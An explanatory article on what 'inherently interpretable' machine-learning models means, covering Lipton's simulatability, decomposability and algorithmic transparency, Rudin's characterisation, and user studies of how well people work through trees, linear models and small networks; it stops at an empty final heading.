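# What "inherently interpretable" means: simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency

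## Models, training and the claim that some models need no explanation

In machine learning, a computer program uses examples to work out a rule for making predictions, instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Researchers call some of these learned rules, or models, inherently interpretable, meaning that a person can understand the model from its own form, without a second model or method to explain it. The usual examples are linear regression and small decision trees, while large neural networks are the usual counterexample. The phrase is common in the research literature, but different writers mean different things by it.

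Most of the discussion concerns supervised learning, which starts with a set of pairs, each containing an input and its correct output, such as the details of a house and the price it sold for. The input consists of features, which are single variables such as floor area or number of rooms. A training algorithm uses the pairs to produce a model, a function that gives an output for new inputs. Stein and Raidl (2026) set out the usual steps in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. The researcher first picks a family of candidate functions and a loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from the correct output, often as the square of the difference. The algorithm then searches the family for a function with a low average loss on the training pairs. Finally, the researcher tests the result on separate data and, if it does badly, changes the settings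 and trains again.

### Algorithm, model and prediction

The training algorithm, the trained model, or a single prediction might be transparent. *Scope of Interpretability*, a section of an early edition of Christoph Molnar's interpretability textbook, treats these separately because a person can understand one without understanding the others. For example, someone may be able to explain that training an image-recognition network produces edge detectors in its lowest layers, but know nothing about a particular trained network or why it labelled one photograph as it did.

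Decision trees illustrate the difference between understanding an algorithm and understanding the model it produces. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows two trees produced by different algorithms for the same small benchmark problem. CART (1984) grows a tree from the top down, one split at a time, and never goes back to repair a bad split. Its tree has 16 leaves (end points). GOSDT, a newer algorithm, searches for the tree with the lowest sum of average loss and a fixed penalty per leaf, and its tree has 9 leaves. Someone could know how CART works without knowing what is in the 16-leaf tree, and could read that tree from top to bottom without learning that a 9-leaf tree would have been enough.

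A person can understand a single prediction without being able to grasp the whole model. For example, one method classifies a photograph by finding the five most similar photographs in a stored collection and choosing their most common label. *Methods Overview*, from a later edition of Molnar's book, describes a case of this kind, in which showing the similar pictures fully explains the prediction. But the model consists of the whole collection and the measure of similarity, which nobody could take in at once.

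People can know the algorithm that trains a neural network without understanding the resulting model. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first course often program the training procedure themselves, but nobody can survey a large trained network, even though every number in it is open to inspection. Stein and Raidl would add that someone can know every line of the procedure and still not understand it. They use "prediction opacity" for not knowing which real-world patterns the trained function encodes, and "learning opacity" for not understanding how the numbers inside the network develop during training, which can be a problem even for people who wrote the training code and watched it run.

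### The model types

Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results to a constant. A toy model of house prices might be 50,000 + 2,000 × floor area in square metres + 5,000 × number of rooms. For a house of 100 square metres with three rooms, it gives 50,000 + 200,000 + 15,000 = 265,000.

Logistic regression uses the same kind of weighted sum to predict a probability. It passes the sum $s$ through the function $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a small model for the risk that a released prisoner is arrested again within three years. The model adds and subtracts single points for age and past arrests, and a table converts the total into a risk of 50.0% for 1 point, 73.1% for 2 and 88.1% for 3. These are the function's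 values at 0, 1 and 2, so the model amounts to a logistic regression with whole-number weights and a constant of −1.

The lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the size of the weights. Training looks for the weights $w_j$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2+\lambda\sum_{j}|w_j|,$$

where $n$ is the number of training pairs, $y_i$ is a correct output, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's prediction and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated features on a common scale and $\lambda = 1$, the penalty moves every weight 0.5 closer to zero and no further than zero. Weights of 5.3, −0.4 and 0.2 become 4.8, 0 and 0. The result is a sparse linear model, one in which most weights are exactly zero, and a reader can ignore the features that have dropped out. (The surviving weight has shrunk too. Rudin and colleagues warn that this side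 effect becomes strong when the penalty is large enough to leave only a few features.)

A scoring system is a sparse linear model with small whole-number weights, meant for use without a computer. Rudin and colleagues give one that screens for sleep apnea. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and 2 more if it is at least 40, and loses 6 points for being female. A patient with a total above 1 screens positive. A woman of 64 with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 32 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4, so she screens positive.

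A decision tree is a branching set of tests, with a prediction at each leaf. Suppose the first test is whether a patient's systolic blood pressure is over 150. If it isn't, the tree predicts low risk. If it is, the tree tests whether the patient is over 60, and predicts high risk if so and medium risk if not. A patient of 45 with a reading of 160 goes through both tests and ends at medium risk.

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule whose condition holds gives the prediction. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, trained one to predict whether a person will be arrested again within two years:

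- if the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict yes;
- otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict yes;
- otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict yes;
- otherwise, predict no.

A man of 22 with two priors fails the first condition and meets the second, so the prediction is yes. A woman of 19 with no priors reaches the last line. A rule list is a decision tree that branches on one side only, and anyone can rewrite a tree as a list by turning each path to a leaf into a rule.

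An additive model replaces each weight with a curve. It has the form

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_p(x_p),$$

where $E[y]$ is the expected output, each $f_j$ is a function of a single feature and $g$ is a fixed conversion, such as the one that links a sum to a probability in logistic regression. In a toy diabetes model, the glucose curve might stand at 1.2 for a patient's reading and the age curve at 0.3 for her age. With a constant of −1 the sum is 0.5, which the logistic function turns into a probability of about 62%. A reader can plot each curve and see what one feature contributes across its whole range. If all the curves are straight lines the model is an ordinary linear one, so linear models are a special case of additive models.

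A neural network is built from layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. For example, a network with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, can compute the distance between them with a first layer of two neurons that compute $\max(0, a-b)$ and $\max(0, b-a)$, and a last neuron that adds the two. For inputs 3 and 5, the first layer gives 0 and 2, and the output is 2. This network has six weights, and anyone can check it by hand. *Methods Overview* notes that in networks of practical size, a single prediction can take millions of multiplications.

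### Reading a model or explaining it afterwards

A person who reads an inherently interpretable model is reading the model that computes the output. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. LIME, a well-known example, takes one prediction of a complicated model and fits a sparse linear model to the complicated model's behaviour near that input. The user then reads the linear model. As Rudin uses the word, an explanation is usually a second model like this, meant to reproduce most of the behaviour of a black box.

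Rudin uses "black box" to mean a function that is either too complicated for anyone to comprehend or a trade secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is a black box because its owner keeps the formula private. Based on the tool's documentation, she thinks the formula would count as interpretable if the company published it.

The COMPAS case also shows that a model fitted to another model's outputs may not use the same variables. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the outputs of COMPAS, which courts were using, found that race mattered in the fitted model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin rejects this inference. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a fitted model can use race to predict the scores even if COMPAS makes no use of race beyond those correlations.

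The line between the two approaches is less clean than their definitions suggest. In the toy house-price model, floor area contributes 2,000 × 100 = 200,000 to the price of a 100-square-metre house. If the average house has 80 square metres, the average contribution is 160,000. The difference, 40,000, is the Shapley value of floor area for this house. Textbooks normally present Shapley values as a post-hoc explanation for models of any type. *Methods Overview* gives this case and others like it, and advises accepting that interpretability is a fuzzy concept. The toy model still differs from a large neural network, because its Shapley value follows directly from a weight printed in the model and the network has no such weight to look up.

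### Rudin's characterisation

In May 2019, *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a paper by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, that has become a standard reference for the phrase "inherently interpretable". Rudin writes that "there cannot be an all-purpose definition" of interpretability because it depends on the domain. She describes an interpretable model as usually one whose form has been constrained so that it is useful to someone or obeys structural knowledge of the domain, such as that risk never falls as age rises, that effects are additive, or that a law of physics holds.

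In a 2021 survey, she and her colleagues express the same idea as an optimisation problem. Training minimises the average loss plus $C$ times an interpretability penalty, subject to an interpretability constraint, and the people building the model choose both to suit the domain. For tables of meaningful features, the penalty is often the number of features or leaves. That penalty would be odd for photographs, because using only a few pixels doesn't make a classifier easier to understand. The researchers concede that a solution to the problem may still not be interpretable enough to use.

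Rudin describes a spectrum that runs from models whose variables a person can understand jointly to models under one light constraint, such as having to rise whenever a certain feature rises. A model with thousands of parameters could satisfy that constraint. A reader who knows only that a model fits her description can therefore conclude that somebody restricted its form for a reason, but can't tell whether a person could work through the model or what its parts mean.

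### Lipton's division

Those questions come from an earlier paper, Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), written for a workshop on human interpretability in machine learning. Lipton often encountered the claim that linear models are preferable to deep neural networks because they are interpretable. He objected that papers "proclaim interpretability axiomatically", without saying what they mean by it. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had only a "quasi-scientific character". His reading of the literature suggested the second.

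He distinguished post-hoc explanation from transparency, which is some understanding of the mechanism by which a model works, and divided transparency into three levels. Simulatability means that a person can work through the entire model, calculating the output from an input and the model's parameters in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each component, whether an input, parameter or calculation, has an intuitive meaning of its own. Algorithmic transparency means that people understand the training procedure, for example because they can prove that it reaches a unique solution.

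Lipton's three levels do not correspond one to one with algorithm, model and prediction. Simulatability and decomposability are both properties of the trained model. Lipton has no separate level for single predictions and covers them under simulatability, where he allows that making one prediction may take little work even when the model is large.

Lipton made the division so that claims of interpretability could be checked. Lipton wrote that anyone who calls a model interpretable should "fix a specific definition" and, if that definition is a form of transparency, can show directly that the model satisfies it. The revised version, published in *Communications of the ACM* in October 2018, kept the same three senses.

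Some later authors do what he asked. *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) describes its models as "transparent by design" and explains that a biologist can carry out the steps behind one prediction in reasonable time and that each part of the model has a clear meaning. Neither criterion concerns training. The older habit also persists. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) covers all three senses and notes that they make transparency more than a yes-or-no matter, but then reports the convention of classifying trees and linear regression as "transparent" and deep learning as "opaque".

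The meaning of "algorithmic transparency" has shifted since Lipton, who used the term to describe how training behaves. Billa and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, cite Lipton's scheme but take the term to mean that the mathematical path from input to output is open to scrutiny, which is a property of the trained model. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* defines it in much the same way. Two papers can therefore call a model algorithmically transparent and be making unrelated claims.

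## Simulatability: can a person work through the model?

Lipton writes that, in the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. His practical test for this, simulatability, is whether a person can calculate the model's output in reasonable time. This is easier to check because anyone can count the steps in the calculation.

Without the words "in reasonable time", every model that a computer can run would count as simulatable under this definition. A trained model is a finite set of arithmetic operations and comparisons, and a person can do any one of them. Suppose a neural network needs a billion multiplications for one prediction. At ten seconds each, a person working without a break would finish in about 317 years.

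Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude. Some of that range depends on the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) point out in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that a decision at a patient's bedside leaves little time for understanding. A scientist, by contrast, may have hours or days to inspect a model. At ten seconds per multiplication, a doctor with one minute can do 6 and a researcher with a 40-hour week can do 14,400. A linear model with 10,000 features is therefore simulatable for the researcher but not for the doctor. Neither could work through the billion-multiplication network, so the definition still excludes some models.

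Writers also disagree about what aids the person may use. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications*, want the intended user to be able to simulate the entire decision process mentally, for any input. They expect this to work only when a model has few features and the underlying relationship is simple. Their example is a seven-line rule list, trained on 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), that predicts the risk of a stroke within a year. The first line applies to patients over 60 with paralysis on one side of the body, the second to patients with a cerebrovascular disorder, and the third to patients who have had a transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain). Without writing anything down, a doctor can work out that a patient who meets only the third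 condition has a predicted risk of 23.8%. But she could not do this with a long enough list of equally simple rules, as *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* notes.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, are more lenient, requiring only that a person can run the model and get the correct output without a computer. In practice, they gave people worksheets with a blank for each multiplication and suggested using a search engine's calculator for the exponential at the end of a logistic regression.

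### The whole model and a single prediction

Lipton noticed that the size of a decision tree can grow much faster than the time it takes to get from the root to a leaf, and suggested that simulatability has two subtypes. A model has whole-model simulatability if it is small enough for a person to take in at once, and single-prediction simulatability if the steps for one prediction are few enough to carry out, however large the model is.

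In a full binary tree of depth $d$, every test has two outcomes and every path passes through $d$ tests. The tree has $2^d$ leaves and $2^d-1$ tests, but a prediction uses only $d$ of the tests. At depth 20, the tree has 1,048,576 leaves, and the user makes 20 comparisons. Each extra level doubles the number of leaves and adds one comparison.

Linear models and neural networks don't usually have this gap, because they use every weight in every prediction. A linear model with 10,000 features needs 10,000 multiplications. A network with 2 inputs, 3 hidden neurons and 1 output needs $2\times3+3\times1=9$ multiplications.

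| Model | What it contains | Steps for one prediction | Time at 10 seconds a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 9 weights, 4 constants | 9 multiplications | 1.5 minutes |
| Full tree of depth 20 | 1,048,575 tests, 1,048,576 leaves | 20 comparisons | 3.3 minutes |
| Linear model with 10,000 features | 10,000 weights, 1 constant | 10,000 multiplications | 28 hours |

The table leaves out additions and the neurons' fixed functions, but including them would not change the order. Reading every test in the tree at the same pace would take 121 days, so a person can simulate a single prediction but not the whole tree.

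Trained trees are rarely full, so the number of operations needed for a prediction also depends on the input. Slack and colleagues show a tree in which one input reaches its leaf at depth 5 and another at depth 10. They count three operations per branch (looking up a value, checking whether this is a leaf and making the comparison) and two more at the leaf. A leaf at depth $d$ therefore takes $3d+2$ operations to reach, which gives 17 for the first input and 32 for the second. Under some time limits, a person could work through the tree for the first input but not for the second.

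A linear model can also be easy to work through for one prediction while the full model is hard to understand, if most of its inputs are zero. A spam filter might have one weight for each of 10,000 words. To score a message that contains 12 of those words, a person needs only 12 weights, because the other products are zero. The recipient could check the result in two minutes and still not understand the filter as a whole.

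For reasons like these, Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. A linear model with enough features, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. On the figures in the table, the network does better than the linear model by a factor of more than a thousand. A model of any type is therefore simulatable only if it is small enough.

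The same goes for sparse linear models. If the lasso sets all but 5 of 10,000 weights to zero, a person needs 5 multiplications to make a prediction. If it leaves 3,000 nonzero, the model is still sparse in the sense that most weights are zero, but one prediction takes a person over eight hours.

In their benchmark of interpretable models, Billa and colleagues define a simulatable model as one that a person can reasonably inspect all at once and use to calculate an output, so they cap the depth of their decision trees. A depth cap limits both subtypes, since a tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves. The benchmark also includes methods that search for short mathematical formulas. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, likewise defines a simulatable model as one self-contained enough for a person to reason about as a whole. Both definitions would exclude the tree of depth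 20, although anyone could use it.

### Calculating an output and predicting it

Other researchers, such as Hase and Bansal (2020) in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, even without calculating its output. In one of their tests, people studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new ones. They never received the model's parameters, so they could not calculate the outputs themselves.

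A person may be able to guess a model's output but not work through its calculation, or the other way round. Most people could guess how a large neural network will classify a glowing film review, though none of them could do the network's arithmetic. If a model has 20 yes-or-no features and outputs "yes" whenever an odd number of them are present, anyone can work out its answer by counting, but hardly anyone could tell the answer at a glance.

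The standard names for the tests come from Doshi-Velez and Kim. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and has to give the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow the explanation to be the model itself, in which case forward simulation is the calculation Lipton describes. If the explanation comes from a separate method, the test can become trivial. Hase and Bansal point out that LIME prints a predicted probability, which a person can copy, so they tested people on inputs other than the ones explained.

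The two papers define counterfactual simulation differently. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the person an input, an output and an explanation, and ask how the input would have to change for the model to produce a different, desired output. Hase and Bansal change the input themselves and ask the person to predict the model's new output. They chose this version because it is easier to run at scale than asking people to come up with changes.

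The scoring system for sleep apnea from the previous section can illustrate both kinds of question. A woman of 64 with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 32 scores 4, and any total above 1 is positive. Hase and Bansal would ask what the result would be if her body mass index were 29. She would lose 2 points and still screen positive with a total of 2. Doshi-Velez and Kim would ask what has to change for her to screen negative. She needs to lose at least 3 points, so a lower body mass index is not enough on its own, but normal blood pressure would take her to 0.

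The two questions are about equally hard for a model this small, but not for the tree of depth 20. If someone edits the input, the user can work out the new prediction with at most 20 more comparisons. If she has to find an edit that changes the prediction, she needs a leaf with a different output. Half of the leaves, 524,288 of them, are on the other side of the first test, and in a bad case she would have to search most of the tree. Answering Hase and Bansal's question therefore requires only single-prediction simulatability, while answering Doshi-Velez and Kim's can require understanding the whole model.

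A person can sometimes answer a counterfactual question without repeating the calculation. Slack and colleagues had people work through a neural network on a worksheet for the inputs −85 and −17, then asked what would happen if the first input were −89. All three neurons in the second hidden layer had output 0 because their sums were negative, so the network's answer, "no", came entirely from the constant in the last step. Changing −85 to −89 makes two of those sums more negative and doesn't change the third, so the answer is still "no". Someone who noticed this would understand more about the network than someone who correctly redid all 18 multiplications.

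Research on language models has mostly taken up the predictive sense. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) defines simulatability as how well humans can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the test out formally. The model $M$ receives an input $x$, made up of a context and a question, and answers $y=M(x)$. Keeping the context and replacing the question gives a counterfactual input $x_{\text{cf}}$. A predictor $P$ then guesses the model's answer to the new question twice, first without an explanation $e$ of the original answer and then with it:

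$$\hat{y}^{(1)}_{\text{cf}}=P(x,y,x_{\text{cf}}),\qquad \hat{y}^{(2)}_{\text{cf}}=P(x,y,e,x_{\text{cf}}).$$

If the second guess is better, the explanation was useful. $P$ does not receive the parameters of $M$. A language model with billions of weights could therefore do very well on this test, but that would be no evidence that a person can work through it.

### Can a simulatable model outperform the person who simulates it?

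*One way to think about ML transparency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Lipton's definition limits interpretable models to human-level performance or below. If a person can step through a model's procedure and reach the same decision in reasonable time, then the person can do whatever the model does.

The post's example is Monte Carlo tree search, a method for choosing moves in games such as Go. From the current position, the program plays out many possible continuations, partly at random. It records how often each first move leads to a win, tries the more successful moves more often, and then picks one of the best. If this were simulatable, a person could play as well as a powerful program just by following its steps. Since nobody can, the method is uninterpretable under this definition, even though people who know it would say they understand it perfectly well.

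The argument conflates a person who has the model with a person who doesn't. One commenter on the post replied that training might discover a radically simple way to model the data that nobody had thought of. Once people had such a model, they could easily step through it, and it would still be better than anything they could do before.

*Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) describes a method for producing short checklists that people can apply mentally. In an analysis of pretrial release decisions, the checklists outperformed human judges and matched a sophisticated statistical model. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports a large body of research in which linear models beat clinicians' intuition at predicting numerical outcomes, such as students' grades. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald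 and colleagues, found formal methods about 10% more accurate than clinical judgement on average in studies of human health and behaviour. This result is weaker evidence for simple models, because "formal methods" covers any statistical technique, including those a person could not work through by hand.

A simulatable model can outperform a person's unaided judgement, but not the same person using the model. I think the objection still has some force for tasks that no small model does well.

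A greyscale photograph of only 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so even a linear model would take 28 hours to work through by hand, and accurate image classifiers are much larger. *How transparency changed over time*, another LessWrong post, concludes that simulatability stops working once a problem needs complicated models. Lipton similarly warns that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model that could match or surpass people on complex tasks, and that insisting on transparent models to win doctors' trust could get in the way of improving health care.

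The Monte Carlo post has a different solution, which is to separate understanding a procedure from executing it. "Decision simulatability" is the ability to step through the procedure and reach the same output. "Theory simulatability" is roughly the ability to study the algorithm for a few hours and then operate it from memory with a pen and a blank sheet of paper. Monte Carlo tree search passes the theory test because a person can learn its rules in an afternoon. But if the program plays out 10,000 continuations of 50 moves each, a person who needs ten seconds per move would take 58 days to choose one move. A large neural network fails the theory test because nobody can memorise its weights.

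Commenters questioned whether pen, paper and time separate a neural network from a tree search, since a person with enough of all three can execute either. One suggested that the real difference is compressibility, or how short a description of the algorithm can be, and the author agreed that the ideas were similar. Another pointed out that a decision tree too large to memorise also fails the test, and the author accepted that large trees are much less interpretable than small ones. A further suggestion was that a person with the training data could retrain the network by hand, including its random starting values, and so would not need to memorise the weights. The author answered that this would make the training procedure transparent, not the model.

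Theory simulatability replaces the limit on time with a limit on memory. The network with nine weights passes, while the tree of depth 20 and the linear model with 10,000 features most likely fail, unless their numbers follow a pattern that a person can learn. Plain Monte Carlo tree search, the post's own example, also does well on this test because it has no trained weights to remember.

Some uses of a simulatable model require a person to carry out its calculation as well as know the theory. Slack and colleagues describe a defence attorney whose client has received a risk score from a machine-learned model. The attorney may want to verify the score and argue about how it would change if small details of the client's record were different. To do this, she has to work through the calculation for this client, and it has to be short enough to finish before the hearing.

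## Experiments on how well people simulate simple models

Researchers can test simulatability by giving people a small model and an input, then counting how many work out the right output. Since 2018, several groups have done this with decision trees, rules and weighted sums, the models the literature most often calls interpretable.

### Trees, logistic regression and a small network

Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant received a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. For each model, they worked out the output for one input and then answered a "what if" question about a slightly changed input. The trees appeared as flow charts and the other two models as the worksheets described in the previous section. For the "what if" question, participants could see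 their earlier calculation but had no blanks for redoing it.

The models had two, three or five unnamed inputs and came from invented data, so participants could not draw on outside knowledge. Half of the correct answers were "yes", and half of the changes to the inputs changed the correct answer. People who guessed, or who always repeated a correct first answer, would therefore be right about half the time. The analysis covers the 930 participants who passed an addition check and said they had really tried.

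| Model | Output correct | "What if" correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Trees did better than both other models on every measure. Logistic regression did better than the network on the "what if" question, but it was not significantly easier to simulate. The reason may be that the two worksheets looked alike. Someone who fills in blanks one at a time does the same kind of arithmetic for either model, and the network just has more of it. (The paper describes a network with one hidden layer of three neurons, though the worksheet it reproduces has two such layers.)

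Slack and colleagues corrected strictly for multiple testing by multiplying every p-value by 28, the number of tests they had considered. For logistic regression against the network, the corrected value is 1.3, although a p-value can't exceed 1, and the uncorrected value is about 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The network's "what if" score has a p-value against guessing of 0.78 with the correction and about 0.03 without it. These two results are therefore weak evidence that no difference exists.

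The researchers count a model as simulatable if people do better than chance, which is a low bar. If everyone who could not do the calculation guessed, half of them would be right by luck. The 64% score for logistic regression would then require only about 27% of participants to have worked out the answer. The same reasoning gives 54% for trees and 20% for the network. These figures are rough because people who tried and made a mistake may not behave like people who guess. Still, they suggest that most participants could not reliably work through a logistic regression with at most five inputs, even with a worksheet that spelled out every step.

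### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues proposed comparing models of different types by counting the operations a program performs to make one prediction. They rewrote each model's prediction code in plain Python and added a tracer that records every true-or-false operation and every arithmetic operation, a class that includes looking up a value. In the previous section's example, the 17 operations for the leaf at depth 5 are 6 arithmetic and 11 true-or-false operations.

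Slack and colleagues preregistered the predictions that people would take longer and make more mistakes as the count rose. People did take longer, both when working out an output and when answering the "what if" question, and some needed more than 30 minutes for a network. Accuracy clearly fell with the count for trees but showed no clear trend for the other two models. Slack and colleagues point out that they tried only a narrow range of counts for these two models, and that some participants may not have understood the worksheets at all.

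They suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than 100 operations. But only the networks were that large, so the difficulty could instead come from something else about networks. The operation count also gives every operation the same weight, although following an arrow on a flow chart takes much less effort than multiplying −85 by −2.42. This difference may partly explain why trees did so well.

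### Apartment prices with visible and hidden weights

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who can simulate a model make better decisions with it. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the models' predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, were identical. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

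In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then went through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those who had a model first guessed what it would predict. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the sale price. If $m$ is the model's prediction, $u_m$ the participant's guess at it and $u_a$ the participant's own estimate, then

$$\text{simulation error}=|m-u_m|,\qquad \text{deviation}=|m-u_a|.$$

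For example, if someone guesses that the model will predict $800,000, sees that it predicts $1,000,000 and then gives their own estimate of $900,000, the simulation error is $200,000 and the deviation is $100,000.

People who could see the weights of the two-feature model had the lowest simulation error, as the researchers had predicted. Those who could see all eight weights had the highest, even though they had everything they needed to calculate the answer. They did worse than people who had seen only the model's past predictions. The researchers noticed this after the fact, which makes it weaker evidence, but it happened again in the second experiment. The negative weight for the total number of rooms may also have confused people. It made up for the overlap between that feature and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms.

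A pilot study suggests that some people memorized the two-feature model. Participants estimated each price before the model and its prediction appeared. After a few apartments, these estimates were closer to the model's predictions among participants who had seen the two weights ($350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot) than among the others.

People who could simulate the model did not make better use of it. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better by copying its predictions. But people who saw the two weights strayed from their model's predictions about as far as people with the hidden eight-feature model did. The third experiment also measured the weight of advice, which is how far people move from a first estimate towards the model's prediction, as a fraction of the gap between them. Someone who starts at $600,000,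 sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $800,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The two groups did not differ significantly on this measure either.

### Correcting a large error

The researchers also chose apartments that the model would price badly. One, which they made up, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it values this apartment $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who saw the weights could in principle have spotted the problem, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't see them. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people strayed from the model's price.

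The second experiment divided all prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people, and the result for the three-bathroom apartment was the same. The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price before they heard about the model and saw each first estimate again when they made their final one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations for why the effect disappeared. In the first two experiments, people made their final estimate with their guess at the model's prediction still on the screen, and may have stayed close to it. Those who could see the weights guessed the model's inflated price more accurately, so their guess could have pulled their final estimate higher. The other explanation is information overload, in which people busy with the weights fail to notice that the apartment is unusual. Someone who has already priced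 the apartment without a model has had a chance to notice this.

The fourth experiment tested these explanations separately. Its 800 participants all used the two-feature model and did not guess its predictions beforehand, so they had no earlier guess to stick to. Half of them saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants who could see the model's weights again corrected it less if they got no message, but visible weights made no significant difference among those who got the message. Sticking to an earlier guess therefore can't be the whole explanation. The evidence for overload is indirect, because the message would help anyone who had overlooked the bathrooms, for whatever reason.

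The experiments don't show that hiding the weights is generally better. The researchers designed the misleading apartments by reading the weights and seeing how a third bathroom would change the predicted price, which would have been much harder with a black box. They had time to study the model as a whole, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another.

### Which kinds of complexity cost the most

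The apartment studies changed the number of features, but longer rules, more new terms or more complicated functions can also make a model harder to use. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, compared several of these factors using decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. Their hand-written rules recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens. A participant might read that a calm alien wants vegetables and grains on a sunny day, and then choose a suitable meal.

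Response times for correct answers rose by about one second for each extra line of rules and about six seconds for each new concept, such as a combination of conditions that several rules share. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules repeated a concept's full conditions every time than when the rules named the concept and defined it once, perhaps because they did not have to look up the definition. How often the individual conditions appeared in the rules had no significant effect. Measuring interpretability by length alone can therefore be misleading, since shortening a set of rules can make it slower to use.

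None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, whereas Slack and colleagues found that people made more mistakes on longer paths through a tree. The difference may come from who took part. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but kept only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. They also told participants to put accuracy before speed. People who can do the task and want to get it right will slow down on a harder question before they start making mistakes. Participants did make more mistakes, and took longer, when they had to say whether changing one condition would affect the result than when they only had to work out a recommendation.

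Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, ran a similar comparison for mathematical formulas. Their online survey drew 334 people, who answered four questions about simulatability and four about decomposability (whether the parts of a model can be understood one at a time). For simulatability, people picked the closest output or the right graph. One question gave the formula

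$$\frac{5x_1+1}{\cos(x_2-3.14)}$$

with $x_1=8$ and $x_2=6.28$. The numerator is 41 and the cosine is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41. The decomposability questions asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes. For example, people had to say whether $5\sqrt{\sin(x-3.14)}$ is bounded and always defined for $x$ between −1 and 1. It is bounded, but it is undefined for every positive $x$ in the range, because the sine is negative there.

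The survey could have revealed formulas that are easy to calculate but hard to understand in parts, or the reverse. Instead, Virgolin and colleagues assumed that both kinds of question were equally good measures and merged the answers. They multiplied the share of correct answers by people's confidence and fitted a formula that predicts the result as a percentage:

$$79.1-0.2\,\ell-0.5\,n_o-3.4\,n_f-4.5\,n_c.$$

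Here $\ell$ is the number of symbols, $n_o$ the number of operations, $n_f$ the number of operations beyond ordinary arithmetic, such as sines and cosines, and $n_c$ the number of times one of those is nested directly inside another. The fraction above has 10 symbols and 5 operations, one of them a cosine, so it scores 79.1 − 2 − 2.5 − 3.4 = 71.2. The much shorter $\sin(\cos x)$ scores 79.1 − 0.6 − 1 − 6.8 − 4.5 = 66.2. The scoring formula was fitted to only 73 data points and explains about half of the variation in held-out scores, so small differences in score mean little. But the result matches the finding from the study of decision sets that length is a poor measure of difficulty.

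### Rules against weights

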